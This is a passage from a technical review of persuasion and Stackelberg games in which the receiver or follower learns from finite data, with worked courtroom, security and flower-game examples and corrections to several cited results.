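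Let $V_K(\pi)$ be the sender's payoff from a scheme $\pi$ when the receiver has $K$ cases, and $V(\pi)$ the payoff when she knows everything and breaks ties in the sender's favour. At the scheme we care most about, $V_K$ tends to 0.3, while $V$ is 0.6. Because of this gap, the proof can't rely on $V_K(\pi)$ converging to $V(\pi)$ for every scheme to show that the maximum converges.

Convergence at every scheme wouldn't have been enough in any case. For example, a sequence of functions could be zero everywhere except for a spike of height 1 at $x = 1/K$. As $K$ grows, the spike moves past any fixed $x > 0$, so the value there becomes zero and stays zero, but the maximum is always 1.

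Sood and Best use *hypo-convergence* instead, which allows the scheme to change along with the sample size. It requires two things of every scheme $\pi$:

$$\limsup_{K\to\infty} V_K(\pi_K) \le V(\pi) \quad \text{for every sequence } \pi_K \to \pi,$$

$$\liminf_{K\to\infty} V_K(\pi_K) \ge V(\pi) \quad \text{for at least one sequence } \pi_K \to \pi.$$

In words, no way of approaching $\pi$ can give the sender more than $V(\pi)$ in the limit, and some way of approaching it gives at least that much. The first condition rules out travelling spikes, and the second ensures that the sender can get the value of the known-prior optimum by approaching that optimum from the right direction. In the courtroom, the prosecutor could use $x_K = 3/7 - K^{-1/3}$. The gap between $x_K$ and $3/7$ closes more slowly than the judge's sampling error, which shrinks like $K^{-1/2}$, so the prosecutor's conviction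 rate tends to 0.6.

To prove that $V_K$ hypo-converges to $V$, Sood and Best start with schemes after which the receiver always has a single best action. Her estimated belief converges to the correct posterior, and because no other action is equally good there, her action converges too. The sender's payoff from such a scheme therefore converges to the full-information value. Any scheme can be approximated by schemes of this kind, so the sender can use them to approach the known-prior optimum. The upper-limit condition holds because, as her beliefs approach a decision boundary, the receiver can only take actions that are optimal at the boundary, and $V$ is already defined so that she picks the sender's favourite among those.

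The theorem assumes that every action the sender relies on is optimal over a region of beliefs, not just at an isolated point. It therefore does not cover the earlier example of the lesser charge, which the judge is willing to choose only when her belief is exactly 0.5.

For the best scheme to converge, the optimum must also be unique, which is never strictly true. Messages have no meaning in this model until the receiver has seen how the sender uses them, so the prosecutor could swap the labels on his two reports and do equally well. Optimal schemes may also differ in more than their labels. In general, if the best schemes converge as the sample grows, they converge to one of the optimal schemes. The sender's payoff converges whether or not the optimum is unique.

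### A judge can have too many files

The prosecutor reports 24% of innocent defendants as guilty when the judge has 20 past cases, and 40% when she has 10,000. More cases make her better at judging any given scheme, but they also let the prosecutor leave a smaller margin, which removes nearly all the benefit to her.

Sood and Best prove that for any prior in the courtroom game, the prosecutor's scheme is most informative at some finite sample size $K$. Once the sample is large enough, his best $x$ is below the known-prior optimum, because at or above that value the judge would disbelieve him at least about half the time. Since his best $x$ also converges to that optimum as the sample grows, its lowest and most informative value must occur at a finite $K$. For a prior of 0.3, that $K$ is about 20. The result holds for any learning rule whose errors are approximately normal in large samples.

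They conclude that the same sample size is best for the judge. This isn't quite right, because her accuracy also depends on how often she believes the reports, which their proof leaves out. When $x$ is at its lowest, a few more cases barely change the scheme but make her less likely to dismiss a good report. Her accuracy peaks at just under 82% with between 25 and 30 cases. The main conclusion stands, since her accuracy falls back to 70% as the sample grows without limit.

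When the judge has seen only two to four past cases, the prosecutor is less honest than he would be with a fully informed judge. With two cases, his best scheme is to report everyone as guilty. The judge then convicts everybody if at least one of the two earlier defendants was guilty, which happens 51% of the time, and she is right in only half of her cases. The prosecutor would rather face her than a judge who has seen a hundred cases. With three cases he reports 58% of the innocent as guilty and with four 48%, compared with 43% for a fully informed judge. Her ignorance makes him more honest only once she has seen at least five cases.

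Sood and Best go beyond two verdicts to games with any number of states, in which the receiver wants to match her action to the state and the sender wants the highest action possible. When the known-prior optimum sometimes recommends the sender's favourite action in a state where it is wrong, they show that, with a large finite sample, the sender gains by being slightly more honest than that optimum. They also state that one finite sample size then gives a more informative scheme than every other size, but their proof doesn't establish this. Many pairs of schemes can't be ranked by informativeness, since each may be better at distinguishing different states, and the proof doesn't rule out such pairs.

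### When a helpful sender says less

Scarce data can also make the sender less informative, even if both parties want the same thing. Sood (2024), in the dissertation proposal *Essays on Learning in Economics*, summarises the claim as "full honesty is not always optimal for finite K". The receiver learns what each message means from past cases in which it was sent. If a sender uses a separate message for each of many rare states, the receiver may never have seen most of those messages. A single message for all of those states would appear in the sample more often.

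The paper's example of this effect doesn't work. It has four equally likely states, four past cases, a specialised action for each state and a coarse action that does well in three of the states. Sood and Best report that full disclosure is worth about −0.09 to both parties and that a single uninformative message is worth 0.11. But by their own rules, under full disclosure there is a 68% chance that the message the receiver gets has appeared in the past cases, and she then gets 1. Otherwise she takes the coarse action, which is worth 0.24 on average. Full disclosure is therefore worth about 0.76, far more than the uninformative message.

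Their general result has a similar problem. The proof lets the sender choose how often each state occurs, but the prior fixes those frequencies. It also assumes that the default action does well in the states the sender is supposed to pool. A receiver who hasn't seen a message then does nearly the right thing, so the sender gains nothing from pooling.

Pooling does help if the default action is bad in the rare states. Suppose an engineer designs warnings for the operator of a machine. On 80% of days nothing is wrong, and on each of the others the machine has one of ten equally likely faults. Each fault has its own repair, which is worth 1 for that fault and 0.9 for any of the other nine. Leaving the machine alone is worth 1 if nothing is wrong and 0 if there is a fault. Repairing it when nothing is wrong is also worth 0. The operator has seen 20 past days and ignores any warning she hasn't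 seen before.

With a separate warning for each fault, the operator has seen the current warning before only 33% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.87. With one warning for all ten faults, she has almost certainly seen it before, and she carries out the repair that was needed most often. This is the exact repair needed only one time in ten, but the average payoff rises to 0.98. Separate warnings are optimal when the prior is known, but here they give a higher payoff than the single warning only once she has seen 120 days.

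### How much depends on the receiver's naivety?

In the courtroom, the prosecutor restrains himself because the judge takes her sample at face value. Suppose instead that she knew the prior and had worked out with certainty that he would choose $x = 0.28$. She would then convict on every G, whatever her sample contained, because she could put any mixture of past cases down to chance. But if her verdict did not depend on the sample, he would report everyone as guilty. The same happens with any scheme that reports some of the innocent as guilty but fewer than 3/7 of them, so no such scheme can be the definite, predictable choice of a prosecutor facing a fully strategic judge. Schemes that report 3/7 or more of the innocent as guilty can be, but she gains nothing from them.

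The prosecutor can also settle on complete honesty, and this does help the judge. If she expects that no innocent defendant will ever get a G, a single innocent defendant with a G in her sample proves that he has not been completely honest, and she can refuse to believhim from then on. He does best to stay honest if she responds this way, the prior is 0.3 and there are four or more past cases. A strategic judge could therefore end up with far better evidence than one who counts, though she would need to know much more about the game.

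The assumption that the scheme is private matters too. If the prosecutor published it, the judge would only have to learn the prior. In intermediate cases, the sender announces a scheme and the receiver only partly believes it. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), receivers suspect that the announced signals may be uninformative, and switch between the two interpretations according to past outcomes. Such a receiver uses past outcomes to check a claim, which should take less data than learning what each message means from scratch.

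A judge rarely learns for certain who was guilty. Sood and Best allow the feedback to be noisy, provided it differs enough across states for the receiver to infer how often each state occurred. Suppose later reviews classify each defendant correctly 80% of the time. If a share $r$ of the defendants with a G are classified as guilty, she can estimate the true share as $(r - 0.2)/0.6$. This correction magnifies sampling error, so near a true share of one half she needs about 2.8 times as many cases for the same accuracy. She also has to know the 80% figure, and the result assumes that she does.

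Missing cases don't always bias what the receiver learns. If courts review convictions but not acquittals, and verdicts depend only on the report and on records from before the trial, the reviewed G cases are still a fair sample of all G cases. But if courts review only wrongful convictions, she will conclude that a G is much less reliable than it is. Someone may also select the evidence deliberately. Bird and Frug (2026) study an agent with a stake in the decision who gives the decision-maker verifiable evidence over time. They derive a condition under which learning succeeds in the long run no matter how the agent selects the evidence. When that condition fails, the agent's scope for manipulation is "essentially unrestricted".

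### When the record has to keep the sender honest

Sood and Best also assume that the past cases come from the scheme the sender is using now. A prosecutor who could change the investigation after the judge had seen her sample would report everyone as guilty, and the judge would trust his reports because of the earlier cases. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, drop the assumption that the sender can commit to a scheme and ask whether a public record can replace commitment.

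The sender is a seller who meets a new customer in each period. A third of his products are worth 3 to the customer, the rest are worth 1, and the price is always 2. If he could commit, he would recommend every good product and half of the bad ones, and sell two thirds of the time. In a single meeting without commitment, he would recommend everything, so customers would ignore him and buy nothing.

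Customers can discipline him if they see the full history of recommendations and reviews. After a bad review of a product he recommended, they ignore him for a while. The threat has to cost him at least as much as he gains from selling one bad product, or he would sell them all. But then any bad product he does sell earns him nothing on balance. If reviews are right with probability $p$, his average payoff is at most

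$$\frac{2p-1}{3p},$$

which is 1/3 with perfect reviews and just under 0.30 with reviews that are right 90% of the time. This is half or less of what he could earn with commitment. Even a seller who recommends only good products gets punished when a customer leaves a mistaken review.

Even with perfect reviews, customers can't tell whether the seller recommended a bad product under the agreed policy or out of greed. Best and Quigley solve this problem with a coin under a cup. The seller looks at the coin before he recommends, and the customer sees it only after deciding. If customers agree to overlook a bad recommendation when the coin shows heads and punish it when it shows tails, the seller can recommend half of the bad products without being punished, and he earns the full two thirds.

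With imperfect reviews, a website can come close to this by publishing less. It gives the seller a good rating for a long run of sales, counts the bad reviews at the end, and switches him to a bad rating for a fixed time if there were too many. Over a long run, honest mistakes average out and rarely lose him the good rating. Customers see only the rating and don't know when the next count is due. If they did, they could sometimes tell that he would recommend anything because a few more bad reviews wouldn't change his rating, and they would stop listening to him.

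The 2024 journal version, also titled *Persuasion for the long run*, extends this to any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk. Coarse statistics can support such an equilibrium without costly punishment.

Withholding data therefore has different effects in the two models. A small sample makes Sood and Best's prosecutor more honest and leaves the judge better off. A coarse rating gives Best and Quigley's seller back the benefits of commitment. If he then recommends half of the bad products, customers gain nothing on average from his advice. A regulator would need to know which problem the record is meant to solve before deciding how much of it to publish.

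### Partial commitment and a certified sample

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, consider a sender who must follow a fixed policy with probability $\rho$ and can otherwise recommend whatever he likes. The receiver can't see which case applies. She knows $\rho$ and has a finite list of possible environments, each with its own policy and sender payoffs, but doesn't know which one she is in.

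The receiver needs to know how recommendations relate to states overall, but not which recommendations came from the policy. In the courtroom example, suppose the policy binds 80% of the time and the prosecutor otherwise reports everyone as guilty. If the policy reports 2/7 of the innocent as guilty, the overall share of the innocent reported as guilty is $0.8 \times 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7$, the same as under the known-prior optimum.

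Before the interaction, a trusted certifier gives the receiver $N$ past recommendations together with the true states, and the sender can't tamper with them. She updates her beliefs about the environment by Bayes' rule. A mechanical test then checks whether every recommendation she might receive is worth following under those beliefs. If not, the channel closes and she acts without advice. Zhang and Li prove that after any sample that passes, there is an exact equilibrium in which she follows every recommendation and the sender has no reason to deviate. Unlike Sood and Best's judge, she understands the game and takes the sender's incentives into account.

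The test is likely to succeed if the true environment leaves her a margin. Let $\gamma$ be the least she expects to lose by disobeying any recommendation. With $\eta$ for the acceptable chance of failing the test, the channel opens with probability at least $1-\eta$ once

$$N \ge \frac{1}{h}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\eta\,\alpha}\right),$$

where $h$ measures how easily the data separate the true environment from the others, $A$ depends on her initial beliefs, and $\alpha$ shrinks with $\gamma$ and with the frequency of the rarest recommendation. All the environments must also use the same set of recommendations. Otherwise a false environment that she can't quite rule out might produce a recommendation that she shouldn't follow.

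In one of the paper's examples, messages recommend the right action 85% of the time in the true environment and 35% of the time in the only alternative. With two equally likely states, this bound guarantees a 95% chance of passing with 36 records. The corresponding guarantee for a receiver who simply counts requires 332 records, because she has to estimate each message's meaning without a short list of candidates.

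Zhang and Li take the policy as given and don't explain why a sender would agree to it. They also leave out reputation and any influence the sender has over the sample. In their setting, the prosecutor's 3/7 scheme has the same weakness as before. It leaves the judge exactly indifferent after hearing "convict", so any remaining suspicion that the investigation is less honest makes the message not worth following. If the judge's list contains only the 3/7 scheme and less honest ones that no sample can rule out, the judge will never follow "convict", however many records the certifier provides.

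## What do Stackelberg games with a learning follower show, and does persuasion need more data?

Computer scientists had met a similar problem in security before anyone studied receivers who learn from past cases. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and another, the follower, responds to it. The strategy is often *mixed*, meaning that the leader takes each action with a fixed probability. For example, airport police might choose at random which entrances to guard each day, so that an attacker can't predict where they will be. In the standard model, the follower knows these probabilities exactly, but a real attacker knows only where the police stood on the days he watched.

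The leader's mixed strategy plays the same role as a posterior in persuasion. Both are probability distributions, the strategy over the leader's actions and the posterior over states, and the follower or receiver takes the best action given that distribution. The optimal strategy also tends to leave the follower indifferent, just as the prosecutor's 3/7 scheme leaves the judge indifferent. But a follower has to learn only one distribution, while a receiver has to learn one for each message. In the models below, the leader knows the follower's payoffs, although in a separate line of work the leader has to learn them.

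### When the follower's mistakes help the leader

In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012), An, Kempe and colleagues modelled an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's strategy, watches for a fixed number of days and updates by Bayes' rule. They found that more surveillance can hurt the attacker. In one example, a single guard protects one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. After one day of watching, the attacker chooses the target he saw unguarded, and the defender's lowest possible average loss is about 0.497. After two days, he has often seen the guard once at each target, in which case he attacks the more valuable one. The defender can therefore guard that target 61% of the time, which cuts her average loss to 0.47.

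An and colleagues also simulated random games with five targets and payoffs between −100 and 100. A defender who planned for the correct number of observations did 49 points better than one who used the standard strategy for a fully informed attacker if the attacker watched once, and 26 points better if he watched ten times. But when the attacker watched ten times, a defender who planned for three or fewer observations did worse than one who used the standard strategy. The results were similar with payoffs from the canine patrols at Los Angeles airport.

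Much of this gain comes from the attacker's initial belief, which the defender knows in this model. In the default simulations, that belief carries as much weight as 55 observations. After ten real observations, it still accounts for 85% of the attacker's estimate, so the defender is mostly exploiting this initial belief rather than sampling error.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, instead study an attacker who treats the observed frequencies as the defender's true probabilities. Their "lazy" defender uses the standard strategy even though the attacker has only $k$ observations. In a zero-sum game, where each side gains what the other loses, this lowers her payoff only slightly. The standard strategy guards against the most damaging response, so an attacker who misjudges it cannot make her worse off.

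She could do even better by planning for exactly $k$ observations, but the improvement is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln(mdk)/k}$, where $m$ is the number of guards and $d$ is the number of targets each can cover at once. With one guard, one target per guard and 1,000 observations, the proven bound on the improvement is about 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. Blum and colleagues point out that many deployed security systems use zero-sum payoffs, so their operators may not need to model limited surveillance.

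The result is weaker when the defender can cover many targets and the attacker sees few patrols. Suppose there are 12,600 equally valuable targets and the defender can cover 126 at a time. The lazy defender spreads her guards evenly and catches the attacker 1% of the time. A defender could instead concentrate on 252 targets and rotate among ten patrols, each covering half of them. She can arrange the patrols so that any five leave at least one of the 252 uncovered. An attacker who has watched for five days will therefore always find a target in this group that he has never seen guarded. If he breaks ties in favour of the group, he attacks there and she catches him half the time.

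### When the follower's mistakes hurt the leader

Lazy defenders can do badly if the game isn't zero-sum. In another example from Blum and colleagues, a guard covers one of two targets, and the attacker gets 1 for hitting the unguarded one. The defender prefers that he attack target 1, where she gets 1 if it is guarded and 0 otherwise. At target 2, she gets 0 if it is guarded and −1 otherwise.

Let $p$ be the probability that the defender guards target 1. A fully informed attacker attacks target 1 if $p$ is below one half, which gives her an expected payoff of $p$, and target 2 if $p$ is above one half, which gives her $-p$. Her best choice is $p = 0.5$, which gives her 0.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. But an attacker who has watched her for an odd number of days never sees a tie. Half the time target 1 looks less guarded and her expected payoff is 0.5, and the other half target 2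 does and it is −0.5. Her overall average is therefore 0 for any odd number of days.

She can fix this by guarding target 1 slightly less often. (The paper shifts the guard the other way, which would send the attacker to target 2.) Against an attacker with 101 observations, her best option is to guard it about 40% of the time, which gives her an average payoff of 0.38. If the attacker has 10,001 observations, she can get 0.48.

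Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, prove that this kind of failure is common. Their theorem covers games in which the leader has two actions, though they say the argument extends to more. If the optimal commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff jumps there, the commitment falls short of its full-information value by at least half the jump as the number of observations $N$ grows. In the guard example, the payoff jumps from 0.5 to −0.5, and the loss is 0.5. The prosecutor loses under the 3/7 scheme for the same reason, which is that the estimate lands on the wrong side of the boundary about half the time.

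The leader doesn't have this problem if the optimal strategy is a single action, because one observation reveals it completely. Full disclosure is the counterpart in persuasion, since every example of a given message then comes from the same state. The problem also doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because the leader's payoff has no jump.

In the other games, the leader can recover the lost value as the prosecutor does, by leaving a margin inside the region where the follower's intended response is best. Muthukumar and Sahai let this margin shrink like $N^{-r}$, for some $r$ below one half, so that it shrinks more slowly than the follower's sampling error. If the leader has $m$ actions, the remaining loss is of order $(m/N)^r$, up to logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes much faster.

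With two actions, the leader can move in only one direction, but with more, the leader must move away from one boundary without approaching another. Muthukumar and Sahai choose the direction with a Dikin ellipsoid, a tool from linear programming that fits inside a region and is narrow where the region's walls are close together. The method requires the region to have an interior, and the loss can be large if the region comes to a sharp point at the optimal commitment. The thin wedges in Zu and colleagues' persuasion example cause the same difficulty.

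A leader can sometimes do better when the follower has few observations. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's zero-sum examples, the optimal commitment is worth 0.5 against an informed follower but 0.75 against a follower with one observation, who sometimes picks an action that is bad for him. With 20 observations, the leader's gain falls from 0.25 to about 0.03. In general, no commitment can beat the full-information optimum by more than a constant times $\sqrt{m/N}$ in a given game. This limit applies to followers who use only the observed frequencies, so it doesn't contradict the larger gains that An and colleagues found against attackers with strong initial beliefs.

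### How predictable should a leader be?

Some strategies are easier to learn than others, so the distance to the decision boundary isn't all that matters. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an autonomous car that repeatedly meets a pedestrian. The car chooses to stop or proceed, and the pedestrian chooses at the same time to wait or cross. If the pedestrian waits, the car gets 2 for proceeding and 0 for stopping. If the pedestrian crosses while the car proceeds, the car has to brake hard and gets −8.

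A pedestrian who knows the car's strategy waits if the car stops more than half the time. The car therefore does best by stopping just over half the time, for an average payoff of about 1. But a pedestrian who has seen the car only once expects it to repeat what it did. About half the time, that pedestrian has seen the car proceed and so crosses, which lowers the car's average payoff to about −1.5. Against this pedestrian, the car would do better by always stopping, for a payoff of 0.

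Karabag and colleagues call the leader's loss from the follower's ignorance the *inferability gap*. If the leader's payoffs span a range of length 1 and the follower best responds to the observed frequencies, the gap at interaction $k$ is at most

$$\frac{\nu(x)}{d(x)\sqrt{k-1}}, \qquad \nu(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is the probability of the leader's action $i$ and $d(x)$ is the straight-line distance from $x$ to the nearest decision boundary. The spread $\nu(x)$ is zero for a leader who always does the same thing.

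The proof first bounds the follower's estimation error, which after $k-1$ observations is on average at most $\nu(x)/\sqrt{k-1}$. The follower can respond wrongly only if this error is at least $d(x)$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of a wrong response is at most the average error divided by $d(x)$.

Markov's inequality uses only the average error, so the bound is often very loose. For a car that stops 77% of the time, the bound allows a loss of 16% of the payoff range after 100 observations, but the pedestrian would misjudge this car less than once in a million times. Karabag and colleagues also prove a bound that falls exponentially with the number of observations for any strategy off the boundary.

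But leaders who want nearly the full-information optimum have to stay close to the boundary. In a simplified version of the car game, Karabag and colleagues show that a strategy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations before its gap falls to $\varepsilon$. For a strategy 0.01 short of the optimum, a direct calculation gives about 10,500 observations.

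They also show that the leader can avoid most of the loss in two cases. If the players' interests are almost the same, the leader can do nearly as well as possible by always taking one action. If their interests are almost opposite, the leader can play as in a zero-sum game, where the follower's errors don't hurt the leader. A learning follower hurts the leader most when interests overlap only partly, as they do for the prosecutor and the judge.

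In simulations of 10,000 random games, Karabag and colleagues penalised the leader for unpredictability. With the heaviest penalty, the leader played a single action and earned more on average over the first 45 interactions than with the full-information optimum, but the optimum did better over longer periods. They also had 24 people in a driving simulator repeatedly meet an autonomous car at a junction. More predictable strategies again earned the car more, even though they would have done worse against drivers who knew them exactly.

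### Learning what each message means

Probine and colleagues extend this analysis to persuasion, which Muthukumar and Sahai left as an open problem. Their receiver counts past cases as Sood and Best's judge does, but starts with one example of each message, so every message has a record. A scheme with some margin again eventually works as intended, and Probine and colleagues study how long this takes.

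Let $p(s)$ be the probability of message $s$ and $y_s$ the correct posterior after it. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the sender's loss at round $k$, compared with using the same scheme on a receiver who knows it, is at most

$$\sum_s \sqrt{\frac{p(s)}{k}}\;\frac{\nu(y_s)}{d(y_s)}.$$

The bound follows from applying the previous argument to each message separately. By round $k$, the receiver has seen message $s$ about $k\,p(s)$ times, so the error in its learned posterior is at most about $\nu(y_s)/\sqrt{k\,p(s)}$. Dividing by $d(y_s)$ bounds the chance of a wrong action after message $s$. Multiplying by $p(s)$, the chance of sending $s$, gives its term in the sum.

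If the prosecutor reports 35% of innocent defendants as guilty, he sends a G in 54.5% of cases, and the correct posterior after a G is 0.55. The other report always means innocence, so its spread is zero and it adds nothing to the sum. The bound is then about $7.3/\sqrt{k}$, which guarantees a loss below 0.05 after about 21,000 cases, although a direct calculation shows that about 300 are enough.

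For the 3/7 scheme, $d$ is zero after a G, so the bound is infinite and gives no information. It is also uninformative for any other optimal scheme with an uncertain posterior on a decision boundary.

We can turn the bound into a sample count for a scheme with some margin. Suppose the scheme is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the known-prior optimum. The sender will be within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum if the receiver's errors cost at most another $\varepsilon/2$, which the bound guarantees once

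$$k \;\ge\; \frac{4}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\sum_s \sqrt{p(s)}\;\frac{\nu(y_s)}{d(y_s)}\right)^{2}.$$

Probine and colleagues print this condition with the squared sum in the denominator. That must be a mistake, because it would mean schemes closer to a decision boundary need less data.

The corrected count is still too high for small $\varepsilon$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the courtroom, the prosecutor has to bring the posterior after a G to within order $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The formula then gives about $1/\varepsilon^4$ cases, while the direct calculation for the courtroom gives about $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The excess again comes from using Markov's inequality, and an exponential bound for each message would remove most of it.

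The formula is more useful for showing how the number of messages affects the loss. With $|S|$ equally likely messages that have the same ratio of spread to distance, the loss is at most that ratio times $\sqrt{|S|/k}$. Doubling the number of messages therefore doubles the rounds needed for the same guarantee, because the receiver sees each message half as often.

The sender can also make learning easier by revealing more. A corollary replaces the spread with the conditional entropy $H$, which measures how uncertain the state remains on average after a message and is zero under full disclosure. If every posterior is at least $d$ from a boundary, the loss is at most $\sqrt{|S|H/k}\,/\,d$. (The printed version omits $k$.)

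### The flower game

Probine and colleagues test whether persuasion needs more data than a Stackelberg game by constructing an example of each with the same decision boundaries. The persuasion example, which they call the *flower game*, has $n$ equally likely states, and the receiver bets on which one has occurred. The receiver gets 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise.

The receiver can also add a side bet against one other state. The receiver gets a small amount $\tau$ for certain from the side bet but loses 1 if that state occurs, so the side bet is worth taking if the receiver thinks the state has probability below $\tau$. The sender gets 1 if the receiver bets on the correct state without a side bet, and 0 otherwise. The sender therefore wants the receiver to be as confident as possible in one state while still giving every other state probability at least $\tau$.

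Probine and colleagues set $\tau = 1/(2(n-1))$. The optimal scheme then has $n$ equally likely messages, one for each state, and gives the sender 1/2. After message $i$, state $i$ has probability 1/2 and each other state has probability exactly $\tau$.

Every posterior in this scheme lies on $n-1$ boundaries. With four states, the receiver bets as the sender wants only if each of the three less likely states has occurred in at least a sixth of the past cases with the current message, which is exactly its true probability given that message. In a large sample, all three reach that frequency only about 8% of the time, so the sender's payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.04. With ten states, the receiver would bet that way less than once in 500 times. The prosecutor lost only half his payoff in the same situation because his posterior lay on one boundary.

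The sender can again move the posteriors inwards, but needs a lot of data to get close to 1/2. Consider any scheme that is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for a receiver who knows the scheme. Probine and colleagues prove that, for small $\varepsilon$, this scheme can come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for a learning receiver only after a number of rounds of at least order

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\left(\varepsilon+\frac1n\right)}.$$

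At $\varepsilon = 1/n$, this is of order $n^4$.

In the proof, these schemes' posteriors are on average so close to beliefs at which some side bet is worthwhile that the receiver needs about $n/\varepsilon^2$ examples of a message to tell the difference. A useful message can appear in at most a $2(1/n+\varepsilon)$ share of rounds. Message $i$ earns the sender something only when state $i$ occurs, which happens $1/n$ of the time, so the sender needs many different messages to earn close to 1/2. Dividing the number of examples by the largest possible share gives the lower bound.

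In the corresponding Stackelberg game, the leader picks one of $n$ actions at random and the follower bets on which one. The leader's optimal strategy is to take one action half the time and split the rest equally among the others, the same distribution as a posterior in the flower game. But the leader can use this distribution in every round, so each observation helps the follower learn it. Probine and colleagues show that on the order of $n^3\log n$ rounds are enough to come within $1/n$ of the optimum.

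Persuasion needs about $n$ times as much data here. The receiver's decision after each message is no harder than the follower's, but the sender must divide the rounds among many messages because the posteriors must average to the prior. The sender could model the posterior after each of the $n$ messages on the leader's near-optimal strategy. Each message would then appear about once every $n$ rounds, and order $n^4\log n$ rounds would be enough, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible.

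The constants in the proofs are too loose to show this difference in games of a realistic size. With these constants, the lower bound for persuasion exceeds the upper bound for the Stackelberg game only when there are nearly nine million states. Direct calculation shows the difference with only four states. In that case, a leader can earn 0.4 out of a possible 0.5 once the follower has seen about 1,000 actions. A sender who used the same distribution after each message would need about 4,000 rounds.

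The theorem covers only schemes that are nearly optimal when the receiver knows them. A sender who will accept less needs far fewer rounds. With four states, a sender who always sent the same message would get only 0.25 if the receiver knew the scheme. But a receiver who had to learn would quickly find that no state is rare enough to bet against, and the sender would already get about 0.23 at round 100. The supposedly optimal scheme earns about 0.04 even in the long run.

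### Designing schemes that are easy to learn

Ideally, the sender would choose the scheme with the highest expected payoff at round $k$, taking the receiver's errors into account. Computing this payoff exactly requires considering every set of counts the receiver might have, and the number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Probine and colleagues therefore propose two approximate methods.

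One method is stochastic gradient descent, which improves the scheme in small steps. At each step, a computer simulates the receiver's past observations and estimates how a small change to the scheme would affect the receiver's actions. This method directly optimizes the sender's payoff, but it requires a lot of simulation.

The other method replaces the learning receiver with one who knows the scheme but sometimes makes mistakes. This receiver chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U(a)}$, where $U(a)$ is the action's expected payoff to the receiver. Mistakes are more likely when two actions are almost equally good, so the sender moves the posteriors away from decision boundaries. A lower $\lambda$ means more mistakes, so it suits a receiver with less data. This method doesn't require simulating samples, but the sender has to choose $\lambda$ well. Either method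 may also find a scheme that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

In the four-state flower game, stochastic gradient descent gave the best schemes up to about 300 rounds, partly because it concentrated the sender's payoff in fewer messages. The receiver could learn these sooner, but using them limited the sender's long-run payoff. After about 300 rounds, the schemes designed for a mistake-prone receiver did well, and lowering $\lambda$ generally raised early payoffs and reduced later ones. This pattern did not hold for $\lambda$ below 30, where the simulated receiver made so many mistakes that the design problem became a different one. The known-prior optimum did badly throughout.

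Probine and colleagues also tested the mistake-prone model on 100 random games with four states and four actions. It again beat the known-prior optimum, and lower values of $\lambda$ again favoured early rounds. But these averages cover only the roughly 60 games where the computation converged for every $\lambda$, and the rest might have behaved differently. They didn't try stochastic gradient descent on the random games because it would have taken too much computation.

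In their last example, a planner sends safety alerts to people entering a city. The city has 40 locations, and each day one of 20 equally likely incidents affects ten of them. People want to go near the centre while avoiding the incident. The planner wants them as far from the incident as possible, so she has a reason not to tell them exactly where it is.

Under the known-prior optimum, the planner's payoff comes from four alerts. In the scheme that stochastic gradient descent found for people with about 100 days of experience, the payoff comes from only two. For the alert that Probine and colleagues examine in detail, this scheme also widens the gap between the best destination and the second best, so people who slightly misjudge what the alert means are more likely to still choose the best one.

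## What can a sender guarantee when both sides learn from the same dataset?

In Probine and colleagues' model, as in Sood and Best's, the sender knows the true prior and only the receiver has to learn it. Suppose instead that a new prosecutor and a new judge have the same case files and neither knows the true rate of guilt. The prosecutor then has to estimate the rate and also predict what the judge will conclude from the files. Camara's *Mechanism Design with a Common Dataset* (2021) studies this situation for any problem in which a policymaker commits to a policy and a single agent responds. It was published at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2022.

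Persuasion is one such problem. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, give the example of a drug company that designs a clinical trial for a regulator, much as the prosecutor designs an investigation for the judge. The policy is the trial, which is a scheme. The response is the regulator's plan, which maps each possible trial result (the message) to a decision (the action). Their paper is about repeated meetings, whereas the common-dataset model needs only one.

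In that model, both sides see $n$ independent draws of the state. The agent may have more data, but the policymaker can't use data the agent lacks. The agent also knows the policy, just as the judge with the old files knows the investigation.

### How badly can the receiver do?

Camara leaves the agent's learning method open and only limits the agent's regret, which is the expected payoff the agent loses, under the true distribution, by not choosing the best response. If the prosecutor reports G for all guilty defendants and for a share $x$ of the innocent, a judge who acquits with probability $q$ after a G has a regret of $q(0.3 - 0.7x)$.

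The limit on regret must be *feasible*, meaning that an agent who knew only the data could meet it. A judge can meet it by picking the response that would have earned the most in the past cases. A judge who already knows the true rate also meets it, because her regret is zero.

How low the limit can be depends on how easily chance can mislead the agent. Camara measures this with *Rademacher complexity*, a standard tool in statistical learning theory:

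$$\mathrm{RC}_n(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,u_A(p,r,s_i)\right].$$

Here $u_A(p,r,s)$ is the agent's payoff from response $r$ to policy $p$ in state $s$, and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. These random signs determine whether the payoff in each past case counts as a gain or a loss. Every response therefore scores zero on average, and any high score is due to chance. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score among the responses, averaged over the random signs. It tends to be high when the policy leaves the agent many different responses to choose from.

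If the policymaker chooses the policy without looking at the data, an ignorant agent can keep regret below $4\,\mathrm{RC}_n(p)$. With $k$ possible responses and agent payoffs that span a range $\Delta$, a result by Massart bounds the complexity itself:

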